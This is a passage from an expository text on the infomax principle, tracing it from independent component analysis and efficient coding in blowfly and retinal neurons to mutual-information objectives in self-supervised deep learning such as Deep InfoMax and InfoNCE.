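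If the sources are Gaussian, both conditions reduce to ordinary decorrelation, which cannot separate them. No other method based only on independence can either, because rotating independent Gaussian signals of equal variance gives another set of independent Gaussian signals.

### The assumption about the sources

Bell and Sejnowski described the reduction in redundancy between outputs as incidental. The network maximises joint entropy, which is the sum of the separate output entropies minus the redundancy, so it can sometimes increase redundancy if the separate entropies rise by more. Raising the separate entropies and reducing redundancy do not conflict if the slope of the logistic curve matches the probability distribution of the sources. Each separated output then uses its range evenly and the outputs are independent, so joint entropy is at its maximum.

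Infomax can fail when the network's nonlinearity is badly mismatched to the distribution of the sources. Suppose two sources have equal variance and are each spread evenly over a fixed range. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent, yet a logistic network that outputs them has about 0.04 nats more entropy than one with weights of the same overall size that outputs the sources themselves. A network that maximised information perfectly would therefore leave these sources mixed.

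Jean-François Cardoso clarified what was going on by showing that the method is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the standard statistical procedure of choosing the model under which the data are most probable. Suppose we assume that independent sources with probability densities q_i produced the data by linear mixing. The log-likelihood of one observation is

ln p(x) = ln |det W| + Σ ln q_i(u_i).

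This is the same as Bell and Sejnowski's expression for ln |J|, with q_i in place of g′. As *Independent Component Analysis for Mixed Sub-Gaussian and Super-Gaussian Sources* (1997) explains, the two objectives differ only by the constant H(X). Choosing the logistic curve therefore amounts to assuming a particular source distribution, with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Speech has roughly this distribution, which helps explain why the method works well on voices. The assumption doesn't have to be exact, but the method's success depends partly on it, even though maximising information seems to be enough on its own.

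There are two ways to relax this restriction. The 1997 paper extends the rule so that it can switch between heavy-tailed sources and sources flatter than a Gaussian, and the extended rule separated 20 simulated sources with various distributions. Alternatively, the network can learn its output curves. *Information Maximization and Independent Component Analysis* proves that infomax and ICA reach the same solution if the family of curves is rich enough, which fits Nadal and Parga's result.

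Independent components are not necessarily the real causes of the data. Shimazaki (2019), in *The principles of adaptation in organisms and machines I*, interprets maximum-likelihood learning more generally as maximising information about the world, but points out that the "causes" in such a model are only assumed. Checking whether they really influence the data would require intervening in the world.

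### Channel capacity and rate-distortion theory

As Linsker notes, engineers also use water-filling to find a channel's capacity. But infomax treats the input probabilities as fixed, so the best mapping under infomax isn't always the one with the highest capacity. Suppose an animal meets four stimuli, A and B with probability 0.45 each and C and D with probability 0.05 each. One mapping has two outputs, one for A or C and one for B or D. Another has three outputs, one for A or B, one for C and one for D. The second has the higher capacity, 1.58 bits against 1, because a sender who could choose the stimuli could make all three outputs equally likely. The animal can't choose its stimuli, and with the probabilities it faces, the first mapping conveys 1 bit and the second only 0.57, so the first is better under infomax.

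Unlike infomax, *rate-distortion theory* includes a measure of how bad each error is. It gives the smallest average distortion achievable at a given information rate, or the lowest rate that keeps distortion within a given limit. If C is a predator and D is food, an engineer could assign a large penalty to confusing them, and the second mapping might then be better.

In 1970, the neuroscientist David Marr looked for a criterion based on usefulness. He proposed that the brain can discard information if it can still tell whether an event has certain features, and he favoured features that tend to occur with many others. He considered unreliable signals a possible reason for treating two events alike, but not a fundamental one. Linsker used noise as the criterion, though he allowed that another measure of similarity might be more useful biologically, for example by helping an animal generalise.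 The information bottleneck, covered in a later section, instead uses information about a chosen target.

### Information shared between two views

In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), Becker and Hinton found a way to favour some information over the rest without specifying a target. They trained two modules that receive different but related parts of the input to maximise the mutual information between their *outputs*. This assumes that different parts of a sensory input often have a common cause in the world.

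A random-dot stereogram is a pair of images, one for each eye, in which the dots are random but shifted slightly between the images. The size of the shift indicates depth. If a patch has ten random black or white dots and the shift takes one of four equally likely values, the dots account for 10 bits and the depth for only 2. Nothing in the infomax objective would therefore make an ordinary layer with limited capacity favour depth. But the dots in one patch are independent of the dots in the next, whereas neighbouring patches of a smooth surface have similar depths. Modules that receive neighbouring patches can therefore share information only by representing depth. In Becker and Hinton's simulations, the modules learned to do this from images of curved surfaces, with no prior knowledge of a third dimension.

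Agreement alone would be a poor objective, because two modules that always gave the same constant output would agree perfectly. Their mutual information would be zero, so maximizing mutual information requires outputs that vary together. For two Gaussian outputs with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, which is 0.32 bits at a correlation of 0.6 and 2.8 bits at 0.99.

That is also the formula for the redundancy between two Gaussian cells, so Becker and Hinton's modules maximise the redundancy that a layer should remove according to Barlow's early theory. By 1985 Barlow saw another use for correlations, describing cells as detectors of "suspicious coincidences", events that would rarely occur together unless something in the world linked them. What the modules learn depends on which views the researcher pairs. For example, if the two patches had also shared a random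 change in brightness, the modules could have met the objective equally well by learning brightness instead of depth. The choice of views became central to the modern two-view training of deep networks.

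## How well infomax predicts sensory neurons

The simplest test of infomax on a real nervous system uses a single cell that responds to one feature of the stimulus with very little noise. By Nadal and Parga's argument, the cell should use every part of its response range equally often. How often each stimulus occurs then determines the whole shape of the cell's response curve.

### The cumulative response curve

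Suppose a cell receives contrast x, with probability density p(x), and gives a response z = g(x) that rises from 0 to a maximum of z_max. If the noise is small and equally strong at every response level, the cell conveys the most information when its output has the largest possible entropy. For a fixed range this means that all levels are equally likely, so p(z) = 1/z_max. A rising curve sends the contrasts in a small interval dx to the responses in a small interval dz, so both intervals must have the same probability:

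p(z) dz = p(x) dx.

Substituting 1/z_max for p(z) gives the slope of the curve, dz/dx = z_max p(x). Adding up the slope from the lowest contrast to x gives

g(x) = z_max F(x),

where F(x) is the *cumulative distribution* of the stimulus, the probability that a contrast is no higher than x. The curve is steepest where contrasts are most common, and nearly flat where they are rare.

For example, suppose a cell has four distinguishable response levels, and 80% of contrasts fall in the middle half of the range, with contrasts distributed symmetrically about the centre. A straight-line response would use the four levels with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and convey 1.72 bits. The cumulative curve would use each level a quarter of the time and convey 2 bits.

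Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, compared this prediction with the responses of the blowfly's large monopolar cells, which come directly after the photoreceptors and give graded responses instead of spikes. *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (Schaffner, Bao and colleagues, 2023) describes his method. Laughlin used a detector to scan photographs of woodland and lakeside scenes horizontally, much as one facet of a turning fly's eye would, and blurred the readings to match the angular sensitivity of a fly photoreceptor. He then divided the scans into stretches of 10, 25 or 50 degrees. To get the contrast at each point, he subtracted the mean brightness of the stretch from the brightness at that point, then divided the result by the mean.

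To measure the responses, Laughlin placed a fly in front of a screen containing a small light. The light matched the screen's brightness, then jumped to a brighter or dimmer level for a tenth of a second. The average responses of six cells lay close to the cumulative distribution of the contrasts. *Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) puts the typical gap at about 5% of the response range.

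This was a good test because Laughlin measured the scenes and the cells separately and had no free parameters to adjust. The test does depend on ignoring noise. Atick (1992) justifies this in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* on the grounds that the light in the experiment was bright.

If cells match their response curves to the statistics of the stimulus, changing the statistics should change the curve. A 2026 review, *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, describes this result in H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly. H1's curve became shallower and covered a wider range when the variance of the stimulus increased, and became steeper when the variance decreased. *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli* (2025) found that in humans, long exposure to an unchanging stimulus redistributes coding accuracy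 to suit the input most likely to come next. Both results support efficient coding broadly, but they are weaker evidence for infomax in particular, because a cell that minimised some other kind of error would also need to stretch its curve when stimuli became more variable.

### Retinal filters in bright and dim light

Atick and Redlich applied efficient coding to the retina's ganglion cells, which send their signals down the optic nerve. Each cell's response is roughly a weighted sum of the light in a small area, so we can describe the cell by its gain at each spatial frequency, as in Linsker's linear model. In natural images, power falls with frequency f approximately as 1/f², so detail twice as fine has half the amplitude. The retina would therefore whiten its output by raising its gain in proportion to frequency.

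Noise limits how much a filter should amplify fine detail. Suppose that in bright light the signal has 100/f² times the power of the noise, with f in cycles per degree. The signal is stronger than the noise up to 10 cycles per degree, and amplifying much higher frequencies would mostly amplify noise. The best filter is therefore *band-pass*, with a gain that rises with frequency and then falls. In the retina this corresponds to a centre-surround cell. If dimmer light cuts the ratio of signal to noise a hundredfold, the signal is stronger only up to 1 cycle per degree. Little detail can then be usefully amplified, so the best filter is *low-pass*, averaging the light over an area without subtracting the surroundings.

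Atick compares the theory with measurements from cats and macaques. The experimenters showed striped patterns of varying fineness, found the lowest contrast that produced a set response, and repeated this at light levels a factor of ten apart. In both species, the sensitivity curves changed from band-pass to low-pass as the light dimmed.

Atick and Redlich's theory differs slightly from infomax. Park and Pillow point out that it minimises redundancy relative to a measure of capacity, so a system can improve either by conveying more information or by using less capacity. The theory's predictions are also incomplete. In *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, Karklin and Simoncelli (2011) object that a band-pass filter need not be round, so the theory doesn't explain the shape of real centre-surround cells. Linsker's first model had the same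 problem of arbitrary phases.

Karklin and Simoncelli built a more realistic model, with 100 neurons that received patches of photographs, 16 pixels on each side. Each neuron took a weighted sum of noisy pixels, put the result through an adjustable curve, and added more noise. An algorithm adjusted all the weights and curves together to maximise

I(X;Z) − Σ λ_j ⟨z_j⟩,

where ⟨z_j⟩ is the average firing rate of neuron j and λ_j is the price of a spike. They chose the output noise to match the variability of retinal ganglion cells, and the price so that each neuron fired one spike per image on average.

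The resulting filters were round and centre-surround. Of the 100 model neurons, 41 responded to light in the centre and 59 to darkness. The neurons that responded to darkness had smaller filters, and in primate retinas such cells are also more numerous and have smaller filters. The model neurons' response curves also resembled those of real ganglion cells, with no response below a threshold. With filters suited to low noise, the model transmitted about 10 fewer bits per image, and it would have needed about 50% more spikes to make up the difference.

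When Karklin and Simoncelli reduced both kinds of noise almost to zero, the same objective produced small, oriented edge filters like those of cells in the primary visual cortex. So the model resembles the retina or the cortex depending on the noise. Matching the noise to that of real ganglion cells makes the retinal result more convincing, but some details still depend on the settings. For example, the share of light-centre cells fell with less input noise, and adding neurons restored the balance.

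### Objectives other than information

Park and Pillow treat infomax as one member of a larger family. Their framework has four ingredients:

- the probability distribution of stimuli;
- a model of how neurons encode them, including the noise;
- a limit on resources, such as a maximum response or an average firing rate;
- a *loss*, which scores the uncertainty that remains after a response.

The remaining uncertainty is described by a *posterior distribution*, the probabilities an ideal observer would give each possible stimulus X after seeing the response Z. The best code has the lowest average loss within the resource limit. If the loss is the entropy of the posterior, its average is H(X|Z). The stimulus entropy H(X) is fixed, so minimising the average loss maximises I(X;Z), which is infomax.

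Other loss functions can rank codes differently from infomax. In one of Park and Pillow's examples, two students take an exam with four options per question. The first can always rule out two options but has to guess between the others, which gives a gain of 1 bit per question and a score of 50%. The second gives 80% probability to one option, correctly calibrated, and divides the rest equally among the other three. This student gains only 0.96 bits per question but scores 80%, and so ranks lower under infomax despite doing better on the exam.

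For a cell that encodes a quantity such as contrast, a natural loss is the size of the error raised to some power m. With m = 2 this is the squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily. When noise is low and the response range is fixed, the slope of the best curve is proportional to

p(x)^(1/(1+m)).

As m approaches 0, this becomes the infomax curve. If one contrast is eight times as common as another, infomax makes the cell eight times as sensitive to changes around the more common one. With m = ½ the sensitivity ratio is four, and with m = 2 it is two. Larger values of m therefore shift sensitivity from common stimuli towards rare ones.

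Park and Pillow extracted Laughlin's data from his published figures and tried values of m from 0.5 to 4. The best value was 0.5, which reduced the typical gap between curve and data from 0.051 to 0.015 of the response range. The measured curve implies that the cells produce middle responses more often than extreme ones, whereas infomax predicts that they produce all responses equally often. With m = 1 or 2, the predicted bias toward middle responses is too strong.

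They describe this as overturning a forty-year-old interpretation, which seems too strong for ten data points and an exponent chosen to fit them. The result also depends on the scale used to measure the stimulus. Infomax makes the same prediction for contrast as for any reversible function of contrast, because mutual information stays the same. But the size of an error changes with the scale, so a different m might fit best on another scale. The 5% gap between infomax and the data doesn't depend on the scale.

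### Maximising reward

Schaffner and colleagues give a reason why m might be ½. Suppose an animal repeatedly chooses between two options, and can't tell them apart if they produce the same response level. Each level covers a band of stimuli of width w, and the probability that both options fall in a given band is about [p(x)w]². If all mistakes are equally bad, the animal does best when every band is equally probable, which gives the infomax curve again.

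If reward rises linearly with x, a mistake loses the difference in reward between the two options. This makes wide bands worse, because the options in them can differ more. The best widths are proportional to p(x)^(−2/3), so the slope of the response curve is proportional to p(x)^(2/3), and m = ½. This fits the blowfly data without further adjustment. But nobody knows how contrast relates to a blowfly's fitness, and Schaffner and colleagues call the result anecdotal.

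They therefore tested the idea on people, whose rewards they could control. On each trial, a participant saw two striped patches and chose the one closer to a 45-degree diagonal. In the accuracy condition, every correct choice earned 15 Swiss francs. In the reward condition, the chosen patch determined the payoff, from 1 franc for a horizontal or vertical patch to 46 for a perfect diagonal. The orientations followed the same distribution in both conditions, with horizontal and vertical about 3.4 times as common as diagonal, roughly as in natural scenes.

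The two theories differ in how precisely people should encode each orientation. Schaffner and colleagues measured precision by *Fisher information*, which is proportional to the square of the response curve's slope when noise is constant. Precision should therefore be proportional to p(x)² for infomax and p(x)^(4/3) for the reward-maximising code. With these orientations, people should encode horizontal and vertical about 11 times as precisely as diagonal under infomax, and about 5 times as precisely under the reward-maximising code.

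In the first experiment, 25 people trained in both conditions on different days. In the second, 61 people trained in one condition each. During training, accuracy on diagonal patches relative to the other orientations improved more in the reward condition. The fitted exponent ended up 0.38 (± 0.14) lower in the reward condition than in the accuracy condition. The theory predicts a difference of 0.67, so the observed difference was in the predicted direction but only a little over half as large.

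The second experiment also tested where the change occurs. Participants trained at only two of four positions on the screen. Before and after training, they rotated a patch to match one they had just seen. In the reward condition, their estimates of diagonals became less variable relative to their estimates of horizontals and verticals, but only at the trained positions. This suggests a change in early visual areas, which are organized as a map of the visual field. The evidence is fairly weak. Under the fitted model, there is about a 4% probability that the effect is zero or in the opposite direction.

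Schaffner and colleagues also trained artificial networks on the task, with a noisy bottleneck between the image and the decision. They trained one network for accuracy, froze its layers up to the bottleneck, and retrained the later layers for reward. This network earned less reward than one trained for reward throughout, however large they made the later layers. The difference disappeared when they unfroze the early layers. We would expect this from the data processing inequality, since later layers can't recover distinctions lost at the bottleneck.

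So infomax was a suitable code when all mistakes were equally bad, but not when some were worse than others. In information theory, all bits have equal value, but Manookin and Rieke (2023) argue in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that an animal can use only information that helps guide its future actions. They suggest that neurons should prioritize information that predicts what will happen next.

Atick answered the general worry about usefulness by arguing that an animal with very specific needs could evolve "bug detectors" that discard nearly everything else early on, but that an animal facing changing circumstances does better to recode its input without losing much. This is a reasonable defence of infomax for a retina that serves many tasks, but it is less persuasive when limited capacity forces the retina to lose something, because then it matters how much each loss harms the animal.

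Barlow also revised his view. In the abstract of *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), which Olshausen reproduces in *Theory of efficient coding and inferential computation*, he wrote that his original hypothesis had over-emphasised compression and economy in the number of neurons. Olshausen notes that the primary visual cortex is "highly overcomplete", meaning that it has far more cells than it needs to carry its input. Barlow still valued redundancy as a guide to which things tend to occur together, much as in his earlier remark about suspicious coincidences. Because a brain has to choose actions under uncertainty, he proposed treating neural activity as an estimate of how likely various hypotheses about the current environment are.

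### What a good fit supports

Park and Pillow's analysis of H1 shows how flexible these models are. The best exponent was 5.75 when they assumed the Gaussian stimuli used in the laboratory, but 8.5 when they assumed a distribution with heavier tails, which is closer to the motion a flying blowfly experiences and gave a better fit. Both are far from the ½ that fitted the large monopolar cells. Park and Pillow don't claim to have discovered what H1 optimises, and they warn that different combinations of constraints and losses can predict the same code.

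Noise can have the same effect as a change of loss. When noise is small but varies between response levels, infomax predicts that a cell uses each level in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of the noise there, rather than using all levels equally. If Laughlin's cells were less noisy in the middle of their range, infomax would predict a preference for middle responses, and the case for m = ½ would weaken. One would have to measure the noise at each level to distinguish the two explanations.

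Researchers can also choose which resource limit to assume. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* (2026) proposes that neurons in the central nervous system usually maximise bits per joule, not bits per second. Its model predicts reasonably well how energy efficiency falls when a synapse's conductance departs from its natural value, with no parameters fitted to those data. But the model assumes that efficiency peaks at the natural value, so the match supports the predicted shape of the decline, not the claim that the natural value is the most efficient.

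Linsker's models showed that a good fit supports an objective only in combination with the assumed noise and constraints, and the choice of loss is another assumption. Laughlin's separate measurement of contrasts helps, but a stronger test is to change one of these factors and check whether the code changes as predicted. The retina's response to dimmer light passes this test for noise, and the payment experiment partly passes it for loss. Neither result singles out infomax, because codes that minimise other losses also gain little from amplifying noise, and the people paid by value moved away from the infomax code.

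## Infomax as a training objective for deep networks

The designer of an artificial network chooses its objective, whereas biologists can only infer what a sensory cell optimises. Researchers can therefore train a network to maximise information, or an estimate of it, and check whether the representation it learns is useful. The strongest argument for infomax in deep learning is that a very common training objective already does something similar, but with information about the target rather than the input.

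### Prediction loss as a bound on information

Suppose a network predicts the label Y of an input. One layer produces a representation Z, and the later layers turn Z into a probability q(y|z) for each possible label. The usual objective, called *log loss* or *cross-entropy*, is the average of −log₂ q(y|z) over examples, where y is the correct label. It is low when the network gives the correct labels high probabilities.

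If q matched the true conditional probabilities, the average loss would be H(Y|Z), the remaining uncertainty about the label. Any mismatch can only increase the loss. So the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|Z), and

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) trace this kind of bound to David Barber and Felix Agakov in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. Since H(Y) depends only on the data, reducing the loss raises the lower bound on mutual information by the same amount.

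With ten equally likely classes, H(Y) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A network that gives every class a probability of one tenth has a loss of 3.32 bits, so the bound is zero. If training reduces the loss to 0.5 bits, Z must carry at least 2.82 bits about the label. The loss must be measured on examples outside the training set, because a network can memorise its training labels.

The same reasoning applies to language models, which predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. A predictor that ignores the text can't achieve a lower loss than H(Y), the entropy of the overall token frequencies. If H(Y) is 10 bits and the model's loss is 3 bits, its representation of the text carries at least 7 bits of information about the next token. H(Y) is the same for two models tested on the same text and tokens, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between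 their lower bounds, even if H(Y) is unknown.

Raising the bound does not necessarily raise the information. By the data processing inequality, the input already carries at least as much information about the label as any layer does. If the early layers of an untrained network lose none of this information, I(Z;Y) is at its maximum before training starts. Training then closes the gap between the bound and the information by putting the information into a form that the last layers can use.

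### Deep InfoMax

Linsker's principle needs no labels, which makes it attractive for *self-supervised learning*, where a network learns from unlabelled data. Researchers usually judge the result by freezing the network and training a simple classifier on its representation.

Maximising I(X;Z) directly doesn't work for many deep networks. *Efficient Distribution Matching of Representations via Noise-Injected Deep InfoMax* (2024) points out that this information is infinite for many continuous inputs and noiseless *encoders* (the networks that produce the representations). When it is infinite, the objective can't rank one encoder above another. Bell and Sejnowski avoided this problem by maximising the output entropy instead.

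Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, used a second network, now usually called a *critic*. It receives an input x and a representation z and gives the pair a score T(x,z). Some pairs are genuine, and others combine the representation of one image with a different image. For any critic,

I(X;Z) ≥ E_genuine[T(x,z)] − ln E_mixed[e^T(x,z)],

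where the averages are over genuine and mixed pairs. This is the *Donsker–Varadhan bound*. If a critic can reliably score genuine pairs higher than mixed ones, the representation must carry information about the input. Hjelm and colleagues trained the encoder and critic together, and found that related formulas were more stable or gave better features.

The *Deep InfoMax* method has a global and a local version. The encoder turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch, then condenses the grid into a single summary vector. The global version maximises the mutual information between the summary and the whole grid. The local version maximises the average mutual information between the summary and each patch. If the summary has limited capacity, encoding the noise in one patch uses up capacity without helping with any other patch, so the local objective favours features that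 many patches share. Both versions also push the summaries towards a chosen distribution, such as a uniform one.

Hjelm and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also tested a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a noisy code. For each method, they estimated how much information the summary carried about the image and trained a linear classifier on the summary.

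| Training method | Estimated information (nats) | Linear classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 93.0 | 39.6% |
| Deep InfoMax, global | 49.6 | 29.1% |
| Deep InfoMax, local | 45.1 | 49.6% |
| Deep InfoMax, both | 101.7 | 18.6% |

The representation with the most estimated information gave the worst accuracy, and the local version gave the best accuracy with less than half as much. Estimated information did go along with how well a decoder could reconstruct the image, as we would expect of a measure that counts every detail equally. (The combined version did better at an earlier layer, where it came second to the local version.)

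### Contrastive predictive coding and InfoNCE

In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) proposed learning from the information that the present shares with the future. They noted that an image may contain thousands of bits, while a label chosen from 1,024 categories contains only 10. They wanted the network to keep the slowly changing features, such as the sounds in speech or the objects in a scene, without having to predict every detail.

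For speech, an encoder turns every 10 milliseconds of sound into a vector, and a second network summarises the vectors so far into a context c. For each of the next 12 steps, the network sees N candidate vectors. One comes from the true future and the others, called *negatives*, come from elsewhere in the data. The network gives each candidate x a positive score f(x,c), and the loss, *InfoNCE*, is the cross-entropy of picking out the true one:

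L = −E[ log ( f(x_true,c) / Σ_j f(x_j,c) ) ].

The best possible score is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), which is how much more likely the candidate is in this context than in general. The average logarithm of that ratio is the mutual information. This leads to the bound

I(x;c) ≥ log N − L.

With 128 candidates, random guessing gives a loss of 7 bits and a bound of zero. If training reduces the loss to 1 bit, the context and the future share at least 6 bits of information. The original derivation used an approximation, and Poole and colleagues later proved the bound without it.

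Using these features, a linear classifier identified which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken 64.6% of the time, compared with 27.6% for an untrained network and 74.6% for one trained with labels. Adding a hidden layer to the classifier raised its accuracy to 72.5%, so the features contained some information that a linear classifier couldn't use.

When the network had to predict only the next two steps, accuracy was 28.5%, barely better than without training. Adjacent slices of sound share a lot of information because sound changes smoothly, but most of that information does little to identify the speech sound. Predicting further ahead is harder, and the network can only do it by using longer-lasting features. So which parts of the signal the designer trains a network to relate can matter more than how much information they share.

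### The limits of measuring information from samples

The InfoNCE loss can't fall below zero, so the lower bound it gives on mutual information can't exceed log N, where N is the number of candidates. This limit is 7 bits for 128 candidates and 12 bits for 4,096. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that two views of a natural image probably share more information than this, so the bound is loose. It also notes that researchers have responded by using large batches or stored negatives. These raise the limit by adding candidates, but reaching 100 bits would take 2¹⁰⁰ of them. According to *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021), SimCLR, a method that compares randomly altered copies of images, performed best with 4,096 candidates.

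Other bounds lack this ceiling, but Poole and colleagues found that these bounds give highly variable estimates when the information is large. The Donsker–Varadhan bound, for example, requires averaging e^T over mixed pairs. Very rare pairs with high scores can dominate this average, and a limited sample will usually miss them.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no clever estimator can get round the problem. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a lower bound that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. If N is at least 50, then with probability of at least 96% the number it returns is no more than

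2 ln N + 5 nats.

To see why, suppose we draw 1,000 samples from an unknown source and they are all different. The source might have infinitely many possible values, but it might have only 100 million, which would give a 99.5% chance of no repeats. The samples look the same either way, so a reliable lower bound on the entropy can't exceed log₂ 100,000,000, about 27 bits. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to it. With a million samples, the limit is about 47 bits, and reaching 100 bits would take around 90 trillion samples.

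CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, enough to certify at most 27 nats, so estimates of 93 or 102 nats have no such guarantee. They could still be roughly right. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that gives up the guarantee to get more realistic values, and stronger assumptions about the distribution can also help. The theorem doesn't undermine the bound for ten labels, since 3.32 bits is small enough to certify with a modest sample. The difficulty arises when researchers say that a network maximises the information in high-dimensional data such as images.

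### Tschannen and colleagues' experiments

If information explained the success of these methods, representations with more of it should generally be more useful. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested this on the MNIST handwritten digits. They split each image into top and bottom halves and trained an encoder for each half to maximise a lower bound on the information between the two representations. This is Becker and Hinton's two-view objective with deep networks. Because anything the representations share must come from the image, the objective is also a lower bound on the information they jointly carry about the whole image.

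They then trained a linear classifier to recognise the digit from the representation of the top half. The same classifier scored about 85% on the raw pixels, and simple networks trained with labels scored about 94%. They used two bounds, InfoNCE and NWJ, and averaged their results over 20 runs. Unlike InfoNCE, NWJ has no fixed ceiling.

In the first experiment, the encoders were invertible by construction. They lost no information whatever their weights, so the true information between the two representations always equaled the information between the two half-images. An exact information objective would have been constant, so it could not have trained the encoders. But during training, the estimates of the information rose, and classification accuracy rose above the level for raw pixels. Something other than an increase in information must have improved the features.

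Tschannen and colleagues next trained an encoder with the same architecture to make the linear classifier's task as hard as possible. The classifier's accuracy fell well below 85%, although this encoder too was invertible and so kept all the information. They also give the simpler example of a compressed image file, such as a PNG, which preserves every pixel even though a linear classifier would probably do badly on the compressed bits.

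In another experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used encoders that could either keep or lose information. The encoders began close to copying their input, which would preserve all its information. The researchers added the same small random noise to both halves, so the noise became shared information that an ideal infomax encoder would preserve. During training, accuracy improved, but the encoders became harder to invert because they shrank some directions of the input much more than others. An encoder that is hard to invert doesn't necessarily lose information in exact arithmetic, but training clearly didn't favour the encoders that preserve information most reliably.

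They also compared three critics:

- a *bilinear* critic, which multiplies each feature of one representation by each feature of the other and adds up the products with learned weights;
- a *separable* critic, which passes each representation through its own small network and takes the dot product of the results;
- a more flexible critic, which joins the two representations and passes them through one small network.

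A more flexible critic can give a tighter bound. With NWJ, the flexible critic gave the highest value and the bilinear critic the lowest. But features trained with the bilinear critic were the best for classification, and those trained with the flexible critic were barely better than raw pixels. The critics ranked similarly for accuracy with InfoNCE, but all three gave values close to the ceiling of 4.85 nats, so we can't learn much about tightness from that comparison.

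In the last of these experiments, they trained two types of encoder until both reached the same value of the bound, either 2 or 4 nats. One was a plain network, and the other was *convolutional*, meaning it applied the same small filters at every position in the image. Both had between 220,000 and 240,000 weights and reached about 94% when trained with labels. The convolutional encoder gave clearly better features. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with invertible encoders, because two networks with the same lower bound can still carry different amounts of information.

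The experiments were small, and a more powerful classifier would have narrowed some of the differences. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that maximal information is sufficient for good features, and the invertible encoders provide it. The experiments don't settle how large a contribution information makes when combined with the right architecture and critic.

### Explanations based on geometry

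Tschannen and colleagues suggest that *metric learning* may be a better explanation. In metric learning, a network trains on an example, a related example (the *positive*) and an unrelated one (the *negative*), and learns to place the related pair closer together than the unrelated pair. They show that InfoNCE can be written as

log K − E[ log ( 1 + Σ_{j≠i} e^(f(x_i,y_j) − f(x_i,y_i)) ) ],

where K is the number of candidates. Each term in the sum is large if a negative scores higher than the positive. When the two views share an encoder and the critic is a dot product, the expression being averaged is a loss that researchers in metric learning were already using.

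This would explain why simple critics did better. A flexible critic can match two representations even if their features are tangled, so training does little to make the encoder untangle them. A dot-product critic gives related inputs a high score only if their vectors are similar, and this geometry also suits a linear classifier.

The choice of negatives is also easier to explain as metric learning than as information estimation. InfoNCE is a valid bound only if the candidates in a batch are independent. In a simulation by Tschannen and colleagues, two variables had a correlation of 0.2 overall but 0.9 within each batch, and both estimates of their mutual information exceeded the true value. Yet researchers often use dependent negatives on purpose. Van den Oord and colleagues got slightly better speech features (65.5%) when all the negatives came from the same speaker, perhaps because the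 network could no longer identify the true future by voice alone. Harder negatives are standard in metric learning, but they undermine the claim that the loss measures information.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the loss does to this geometry. They considered encoders f that scale every output to length 1, so all the outputs lie on the surface of a sphere. As the number of negatives grows, and after subtracting a constant that depends only on that number, the loss approaches

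−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)] + E_x[ ln E_x′[ e^(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) ] ],

where x and y are two views of the same image, x′ is an unrelated image, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The first term is lowest when both views get exactly the same output, which Wang and Isola call perfect *alignment*. The second is lowest when the outputs are spread evenly over the sphere, which they call perfect *uniformity*. In experiments on images and text, both properties went along with better performance. Training directly for the two properties gave features as good as those from the contrastive loss, or better.

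Neither term treats all reversible re-codings as equivalent. Suppose the outputs are spread evenly around a circle, with each class on its own stretch. Cutting the circle into a thousand arcs and shuffling them is reversible, so mutual information stays the same, and the outputs are still spread evenly. But two views on either side of a cut may now be far apart, and each class is scattered around the circle, so a linear classifier can't separate it from the rest.

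Part of the infomax principle remains in this account. Wang and Isola note that the second term, with its sign reversed, can serve as an estimate of the entropy of the features. If we treat the random differences between views as noise, the two aims resemble the two terms of Linsker's formula, R = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

Spreading outputs evenly also assumes something about the world. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, show that several popular methods favour features that divide the data into groups of about equal size. They trained networks on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, in batches that each contained only two or eight classes, while keeping each image as likely to appear overall as before. Classification accuracy fell by 11.2 points for SimCLR and by 17.7 for two other methods that spread out their outputs,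 but by only 0.1 for a network that learned by filling in missing parts of images. When they changed one method to favour groups of very unequal size, it learned better features from a collection of wildlife photographs in which some species are much more common than others. The assumption is similar to the one in Bell and Sejnowski's choice of output curve.

### Infomax with constraints

Linsker's principle applies only to a chosen set S of allowed mappings. A defender of infomax can therefore say that invertible encoders only show what happens when S is too broad, and that the right constraints make information a useful training objective again.

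Ozsoy, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning with an Information Maximization Criterion*, put this into practice. Shannon's measure counts any dependence between two representations, including complicated ones that are useless to a linear classifier. They replaced it with a measure that uses only variances and correlations, and then simplified it to the objective

ln det(R₁ + εI) + ln det(R₂ + εI) − (2/ε) E[‖z₁ − z₂‖²],

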